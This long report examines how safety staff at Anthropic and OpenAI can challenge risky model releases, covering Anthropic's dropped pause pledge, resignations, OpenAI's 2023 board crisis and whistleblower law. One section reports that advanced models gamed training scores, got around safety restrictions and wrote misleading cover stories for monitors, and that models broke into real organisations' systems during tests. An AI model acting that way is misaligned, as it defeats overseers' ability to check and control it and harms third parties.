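Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to break a public promise to do so, and a pause would have been a believable warning to everyone else because it would have hurt Anthropic itself. A report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk and justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would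 weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

They eventually accepted the change. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the exception for careless rivals had always made the promise conditional. They preferred that Anthropic back away from the promise openly rather than abandon it when it became hard to keep. But they thought the company could have kept more firm commitments, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a requirement that the board approve especially capable models.

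Critics can also object to the timing. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The company therefore removed the rule before it became very burdensome to follow. Karnofsky answers that a change at the last moment would have looked much worse, and that the old policy was already distorting the company's risk assessments. He had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025.

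He also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this. OpenAI's delay of Astra in August is a small exception, since the company attributed it to its *Preparedness Framework*. It suggests that a written rule can influence executives who are already worried.

### What an employee can still cite

Suppose an Anthropic security engineer discovers that thieves could probably copy a powerful model during training. If the model lacked the ASL-3 security it needed, she could quote the sentence in the 2025 policy that said training would pause. Her manager would then have to dispute her evidence or explain why the sentence did not apply.

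She could not have enforced it, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. They could also approve temporary measures that gave equivalent protection. Still, she would have been asking the company to keep its word, which is easier than asking it to accept her view of the risk.

Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. If a model lacked them, a safety employee could report a breach, though GovAI says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even then. If the model needed stronger security than ASL-3, she could cite only a recommendation to the industry or a missed target on the Roadmap. Karnofsky has a private document describing when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, but she can hardly hold the company to it.

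She did gain something from the new policy. Staff can now report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the directors receive quarterly updates on all these reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. Staff may also find it easier to get an alarming result into a Risk Report now that including it no longer triggers a pause.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to show the full, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. In July 2026, it reduced the promised audience to at least 200 employees. An engineer outside that group cannot check whether the full report includes her finding.

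Anthropic's executives also have less freedom to use the argument they favour most, that other companies' models are already dangerous. If they justify going ahead largely on that ground, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the Risk Report. An objector could insist on that approval. But the chief executive and the officer sign off the report first, and they could avoid the requirement by giving a different main reason.

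### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation in February 2026, a couple of weeks before the new policy came out. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say why he was leaving, according to CNN, and referred to Anthropic only vaguely.

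The remarks that CNN quotes give no evidence that his departure was connected with the policy change. CNN mentions no memo or appeal from him before he left. Anthropic thanked him for his research and said that he had not been head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly.

Sharma's letter attracted attention but did not identify a particular decision for Anthropic to defend or reverse. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, objected specifically to its advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could use people's private confessions to manipulate them. OpenAI could have addressed her objection by changing those plans.

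### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years working on how to train models, not on safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly".

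He thought people at OpenAI had not really grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment.

Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Nolan does not report that Coxon first made a proposal to Anthropic's executives or appealed a decision. He objected to the race as a whole, which no single executive could have ended by granting a request.

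Two senior colleagues publicly supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

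Hubinger was still Anthropic's alignment lead in late November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic therefore seems to tolerate very harsh statements about AI risk from senior staff. It is less clear how it would treat someone who publicly opposed a particular launch, because Hubinger and Marks were largely saying what the company's leaders say.

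Five days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay in which he called on the industry to pace its development and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Coxon's resignation may have encouraged him to publish, but he had other reasons, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the following month.

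### When Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic did slow some of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. For several weeks it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks and receive scores.

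Nolan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI paused training partly because of growing concern among researchers, including a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies. If so, staff had some influence. But the companies were also investigating break-ins by their models, and either might have paused for that reason alone. Nolan does not say who at Anthropic gave the order.

The other known delay is more interesting because no known break-in forced it. In November an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Pretraining, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, is the first and usually the largest stage of training, so postponing it delays every later stage.

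The old rule would have required a similar delay if a model's security had not met the necessary standard. Anthropic appears to have chosen to delay a model without that rule, which supports Karnofsky's claim that the company does not need a binding promise to act cautiously. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a spokesperson answering a critical article, and Mills does not report which model was delayed, for how long or who made the decision. A security engineer may have asked for the delay and got it, or executives may have planned it from the beginning.

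### The warnings of November 2026

Mills's article, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

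The sources said these models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. As reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, the model also gets better at earning high scores by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Some advanced models also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Korbak and Balesni had wanted companies to avoid making this weakness worse.

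Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

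Mills's article is good evidence that a serious argument was going on, but much weaker evidence of what most employees thought. Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and they are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled people. But Mills does not say how many worked at each company, and some of those she interviewed about the debate were outsiders. Alarmed people also have more reason to talk to a reporter.

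It also does not describe anyone being refused a request to hold back a particular model. The employees feared what executives would do, and the companies had not yet released the models in question. Some of the executives' public statements resembled the employees' own. Sam Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell outsiders only limited products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. That would reduce the danger of customers misusing a model. It would not help if the model itself was hard to control, and according to Business Today, researchers warn that internal testing and use are risky too. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a company's own tests.

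Objecting would also be harder if the company only used its models internally. A launch has a date, a review and an approval that an objector can try to postpone. If the company never launches the model, she would have to object to training it or to letting colleagues use it, and those decisions may happen gradually. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a discussion of a risky internal model within 30 days of determining that the policy covers it, and staff may already depend on the model by then.

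Democratic politicians responded quickly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

### The directors, the trustees and the stock market

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose any change, and the board to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If Anthropic followed this procedure when it dropped the pause commitment, the directors approved the new version and the trustees had a chance to object. The company's announcement does not mention the trustees' views.

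There is no comparable evidence that the board or the trust ordered the summer pauses or the pretraining delay. Nolan's article does not mention either body, and neither do the parts of Anthropic's statement that Mills quotes. They may have pressed for caution in private, since directors rarely publicise disagreements with a chief executive. But an employee deciding whether to approach them has no known example of either body stopping work that Anthropic's executives wanted to continue.

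There is also little evidence yet about the effect of the stock-market listing. Anthropic changed its policy nine months before its shares began trading, and both Sharma and Coxon had left by then. The prospect of a listing could have mattered earlier, because in February CNN was already describing Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards one. But Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were about competitors and regulation, and they would have applied to a private company too.

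Mills's article appeared on the fourth day of trading. Before the market opened that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to a Yahoo Finance report cited by IBTimes UK. IBTimes UK did not link the fall to the article. Even if the timing was a coincidence, a falling price may worry executives and the many employees who own stock.

The listing could also help an objector. Nolan notes that companies going public must disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked and an employee had written a memo explaining that it did not, the company might have to answer to shareholders as well as to her. Executives would then have a financial reason to read her memo carefully, though they might also prefer that she had not written it.

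## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive after two of his most senior colleagues gave them evidence that he misled people. This is the only publicly known case of a leading AI company's board dismissing its chief executive. The appeal to the directors succeeded at first, but Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

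A tester who asks a board to postpone a launch is relying on it to overrule the chief executive. If the chief executive defies the order, the board's main remedy is to replace him. OpenAI's directors removed Altman, though not to stop a particular release.

### The directors' legal position

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the nonprofit's board was responsible for managing AI research in the best interests of society. Microsoft had a large stake in the business but no seat on the board.

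Several people involved later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused the defendants of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. The directors do not manage the nonprofit themselves, but they choose the chief executive, judge his work, and may dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reports.

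OpenAI's directors therefore had no duty to protect Microsoft's investment. Its bylaws also allowed a majority of them to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six, so four votes were enough. The six were Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

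Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that less than two months earlier, an interviewer had asked Toner on stage whether she would ever use the board's power to stop OpenAI's work on artificial general intelligence. She avoided the question.

### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three outsiders voted on 16 November to remove Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told him the next day, minutes before the public announcement, and removed Brockman as the board's chair. In the announcement, the board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, as Fortune (2023) reported, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

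Brockman and three researchers resigned within hours. According to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. By Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but the two sides missed their deadline for a deal.

On Sunday Murati and other executives pushed for a new board. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Two other candidates had reportedly turned down an executive post, and Dario Amodei had declined to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic.

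Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman their own new AI research team, which OpenAI's other employees could join. On Monday 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The other three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman, but they gave way even though nobody could outvote them and no court had ordered them to take him back.

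On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and he returned the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former technology executive who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

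### What the directors knew about safety reviews

Toner explained the decision publicly in May 2024 on the TED AI Show podcast. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She said Altman had also failed to tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's "small number of formal safety processes", so they could not tell whether those processes worked.

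The ChatGPT complaint is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI launched the chatbot as a research preview and a board does not need advance notice of every experiment. But it suggests the directors could not count on hearing about a launch beforehand.

Two later incidents involved the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. In one, GPT-4 went into use in India before the group had approved it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the India release one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

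In the other incident, Altman said a new model did not need the group's approval. Murati testified in a video deposition that he told her OpenAI's legal department had decided this. She checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the department. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

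Musk's lawyers made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Schizer testified that, if this was true, the directors could not have accepted it even if the model had turned out to be safe. But Musk's side still had to prove the claim, and Murati's answer shows only that she believed Altman had misreported legal advice. Press accounts also disagree on whether McCauley's evidence about India concerned GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

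Murati could check Altman's statement by asking a colleague, but outside directors had much less opportunity to do so. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main source of information about the company". The directors relied on senior staff to tell them when that information was wrong.

Toner said two executives came to the board with concerns and later sent screenshots and other documents. She testified at the trial that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The New Yorker reported that he and others compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other material at the board's request. The dossier included accusations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors,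 particularly about safety.

Few employees could have made such an appeal. Sutskever was a director, and Murati ran much of the company. A tester who knew about the India deployment might have had no way to contact a director. Toner also said the board had found that employees were scared to go against Altman.

The witnesses have their own biases. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after the dispute, and Musk owns a rival company, which OpenAI says is the main reason he sued. However, the witnesses were under oath, and Murati's account of the legal advice is specific enough for Kwon to contradict if it is false.

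### The WilmerHale review and Altman's defenders

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous directors. WilmerHale found that the reason for the dismissal was not a worry that OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that it was developing them too fast. Nor was it a worry about the company's finances or about what it had told customers, partners and investors.

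The firm also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor said the review found that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale's finding on product safety is good evidence against the popular story that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence against Toner's accusation that he gave false information about safety processes. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he says about safety reviews without thinking any particular product is unsafe. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that Taylor responded to Toner's interview by repeating the finding. It does not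 contradict her account of Altman's honesty.

Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence, because OpenAI released only the summary. Fortune (2024) observed that the summary cleared the directors for firing Altman but also found that they had not needed to fire him. Toner and McCauley complained that employees, the press and the public could not read the full findings. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), they said that deception and "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

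Altman's defenders had reasonable points too. The directors had not heard his side, and some of their evidence concerned his management rather than safety. Murati said her criticism was "completely management related". According to Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, the journalist Kara Swisher thought the directors had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour and called them a "clod of a board".

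Toner also had a personal quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper suggesting that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush out their own products. Altman told her that the paper had harmed OpenAI and sought support for removing her from the board, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. McCauley testified that he misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner to go. If she is right, this was further evidence of his dishonesty, but the quarrel also gave Toner a reason to act before he could remove her.

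D'Angelo's decisions are a useful check on both accounts. He voted to dismiss Altman, but he was on the board that, after the review, unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have decided that the evidence was less serious than he had thought, or that removing Altman a second time would do more harm than good.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The board also elected three new directors and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline might have helped someone who knew about the India deployment but had no access to a director. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked the same safety experience.

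### Did the board explain itself badly?

The directors accused Altman of not being candid but gave hardly any details. They had not warned Microsoft or prepared the staff. Toner disclosed very little in an interview the following month, and she gave a fuller account six months after the dismissal. Employees who wanted to know what Altman had done therefore heard mostly from him and his supporters.

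The directors may have had a good reason to say little. Their best evidence came from Murati and Sutskever, who had complained in confidence, and describing it could have exposed them both while Altman was trying to return.

But a better explanation would probably not have kept Altman out. Murati and Sutskever already knew the evidence because they had supplied it, yet both supported his return within days. Later disclosures did not lead to his removal either, though by then the new directors had publicly backed him, and it would have been harder for staff to reopen the argument.

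If poor communication was the main problem, directors should find it much easier to delay one release than to remove a chief executive. They could tell staff that a safeguard had failed a test and that the launch would wait until engineers had fixed it, without calling anyone a liar or identifying an informant. They might have to keep the details from the public, especially if the test had revealed a way to carry out a cyberattack, but directors could share them with the executives and engineers whose cooperation they needed.

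### Did employees follow their shares?

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of OpenAI shares, including employees' shares, that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the purchase in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

This gave many employees a strong reason to want him back, but they may also have admired him, thought the dismissal unfair, or feared losing their jobs. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, refusing would have stood out, which would have mattered most to anyone who expected Altman to win. Because 97 per cent of staff signed, too few held out to test whether people with more shares were more likely to support him.

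If equity was decisive, a short launch delay should provoke much less resistance than Altman's dismissal did. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million, about as much as Daniel Kokotajlo later put at risk. If the company collapses, she could lose nearly all of it. If a month's delay reduces the company's value by 1 per cent, she loses $20,000 on paper and may recover it when the model comes out. She might complain about the delay but would be very unlikely to resign.

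Resistance to a delay would be greater just before a share sale or stock-market listing, or if investors saw the delay as a sign that the company was falling behind. Directors would then face pressure from the employees whose safety concerns they were trying to address, because those employees also own shares.

### Was the power too destructive to use?

According to the employees' letter, the directors told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with" its mission. In theory it could be, since a nonprofit meant to protect humanity from dangerous AI might do so by shutting down its own laboratory.

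Microsoft's offer made this much less plausible. If the directors had held out, Altman and most of OpenAI's researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. The directors would have lost what influence they had without stopping the technology. By reinstating Altman, they at least kept the nonprofit in control and obtained an investigation. Even directors who distrusted him and didn't care about investors could have decided that reinstating him was better for the mission.

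Murati's testimony supports this explanation. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she said Altman created chaos and told different people different things, but that she backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She presumably had shares to protect as well, so her evidence does not rule out a financial motive. But it shows that someone could accept much of the case against Altman and still think that dismissing him would do too much damage.

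The directors had evidently not expected to face that choice. WilmerHale found that they thought the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilise OpenAI. In November 2026 Toner told the Decoder podcast that she would "of course" make the same decision again and that the directors had known it would be painful (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). These accounts are compatible, because the directors could have expected a week of anger without expecting nearly all the staff to threaten to leave.

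Unlike Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator, OpenAI's directors used their most drastic power, but they could not keep Altman out once his supporters had ensured that doing so would mean losing the company. Later chief executives can see that their own dismissal might not last, which weakens the threat even though the law still allows boards to dismiss them.

Delaying one model would avoid much of this. Customers could keep using the previous version, and Microsoft would have little reason to hire 700 people because a launch had slipped by a month. The directors could also reschedule the launch once the safeguards worked, but they could not easily regain a chief executive's trust after firing him. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's safety committee, which gained the authority to delay releases in 2024, should find that power much easier to use than the earlier directors found their power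 to fire the chief executive.

The delay would still depend on the chief executive's cooperation. He controls the staff who run the launch and much of the information that directors receive, so he could describe the release as a limited trial or claim that the reviewers had approved it. Toner argued in the same 2026 interview that the future should not depend on one trustworthy person and that more people with different perspectives should be involved in decisions. Directors who heard directly from testers would be harder to mislead. But if a popular chief executive threatened to resign over a delay and take staff with him, the directors would face much the same choice as in November 2023.

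## Protection from outside: whistleblower law, open letters and unions

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power by firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, but had to reinstate him within a week. The mine safety directors Braithwaite studied had less authority but did better, because they could quietly ask a government inspector to insist on a repair. An overruled researcher at an AI company has no such inspector, but she might get similar help from whistleblower law, a public letter, organised colleagues or politicians.

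### California's SB 53

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so the state's employment law covers many of their safety staff. It has long protected employees who tell a superior or a government agency that their employer is breaking the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this left a gap for AI, because a company can often create a new danger without breaking any law.

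SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, fills part of the gap. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January, LawAI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI had passed the revenue threshold as well. Anthropic and Google have released much more capable models since then, so the list is probably longer now.

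Any employee can report that her company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself. "Covered employees" can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester almost certainly qualifies, but someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide who is covered.

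The law's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. A California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late changes of this kind for narrowing who is eligible.

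A covered employee can report her concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting or make her sign a contract that prevents it. If she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. The law (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025) also lets a judge intervene before the case ends, and requires the judge to consider whether the company's conduct has frightened her colleagues.

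That burden of proof could decide cases that outsiders cannot judge. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. A court could make OpenAI produce strong evidence for its explanation only if the law protected her concerns, and it probably did not protect an objection to a lawful product on grounds of child safety.

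Legal protection also depends on who receives the concern. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October involved a dispute over their contact with outside evaluators. SB 53 does not mention evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator has less protection than one who takes it to the Attorney General.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. An employee who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except those whom the employee has accused. A tester's warning can therefore reach the directors without an executive presenting it, which OpenAI's arrangements for its Safety and Security Committee did not guarantee. But if the launch is two weeks away, the directors may not read the warning until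 long after the launch.

### Where protection stops

The tester in the earlier example found that a short series of ordinary-looking requests defeats a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The chief executive has read her finding, judged the risk acceptable and decided to launch. The tester thinks this is reckless, because criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals. The company's policy does not forbid the launch.

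SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping human control. On LawAI's reading, an attack that a person directs does not count, however large.

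| What the tester reports to the Attorney General | Does SB 53 protect her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals could use the model to attack hospitals | Probably not | A person would be directing the attack |
| The model could launch such an attack by itself | Yes, as a covered employee | The definition includes it if the harm is large enough |
| The model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, as a covered employee | The definition includes it if the harm is large enough |
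| The chatbot may contribute to many separate suicides | Probably not | The deaths would not come from a single incident |
| The company skipped a step that its published safety framework requires | Yes, as any employee | A large developer must follow its own framework |
| The company misled the public about a catastrophic risk | Yes, as any employee | SB 53 bans this, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |

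Her actual finding is in the first row. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the company had broken its own framework, since SB 53 makes that a breach of state law. But if the chief executive honestly concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, he may have followed the framework, in which case she would have no breach to report.

Alex Turner would have had a similar problem with Google's Pentagon contract. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and he was worried about lawful uses.

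Even a protected report might not affect the launch. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. The Attorney General's office would first have to understand a technical warning, and it has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

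SB 53 makes the middle steps of escalation safer, but it does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press or posts her warning online, even if the danger is imminent. It therefore does little for someone who wants to resign and say why publicly.

The anonymous channel also works less well for staff who have already objected internally, because the memos and appeals that strengthen their case make them easier to identify. A November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten warns that employees often complain internally first and blow the whistle only when nobody listens, so the company can easily guess who did it. Companies can also check who opened a leaked document unusually often, and SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying to identify an anonymous employee. The post recommends talking to Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to technology workers, before doing anything.

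### Europe, Congress and the securities regulator

The EU's AI Act offers broader protection in some respects. Article 87 extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees, and LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which matters when both partners work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if she has reported the problem and the authorities have failed to act in time. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches anonymously.

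Unlike California's officials, the Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its sale in the EU or withdraw it, under Article 93, and can fine a developer that refuses. This makes the Commission the nearest equivalent to Braithwaite's inspector. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the largest risks, so a release that is reckless but legal in California might be illegal in the EU.

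But our tester works in San Francisco. She could send a report to EU authorities, but she could hardly count on EU law to get her job back. Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU as well.

In the United States, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would help an overruled safety employee most. It would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill summary in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) includes no minimum number of deaths. An employee could therefore report a lawful release she considered dangerous, even if the harm would come from criminals using the model rather than from the model itself.

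The bill would also protect contractors. Employees could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. An employee whose company retaliated would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the employee could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away.

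The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions in 2025. In late September 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

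Congress might change California's rules first. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would replace state laws on the safety of the most advanced models with federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since been reworking it to override only weaker state laws. It is not yet clear how either version would affect SB 53's protection for employees.

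Securities law already covers some of these disputes, because Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. They said the agreements made staff waive their right to rewards for reporting misconduct and required them to get OpenAI's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and it had already dropped its ban on criticism by former staff.

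The complaint concerned employees' freedom to report, not any particular model. Coons's office cites the same problem in its case for the federal bill, arguing that restrictive agreements deter AI employees from going to the government. The SEC may also become more useful to objectors now that Anthropic, like Google's parent company, is publicly traded. If either company told investors that a safeguard worked when it did not, an employee could report that to the SEC and might receive a reward.

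A company's own whistleblowing policy can cover concerns that no law protects. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic has one too. But the company usually interprets its own policy, investigates the complaint and decides what to do about it. SB 53 improves on this by requiring large developers to run a reporting channel and to tell their directors what comes through it.

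### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or take away vested shares to punish it.
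- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, so current and former staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

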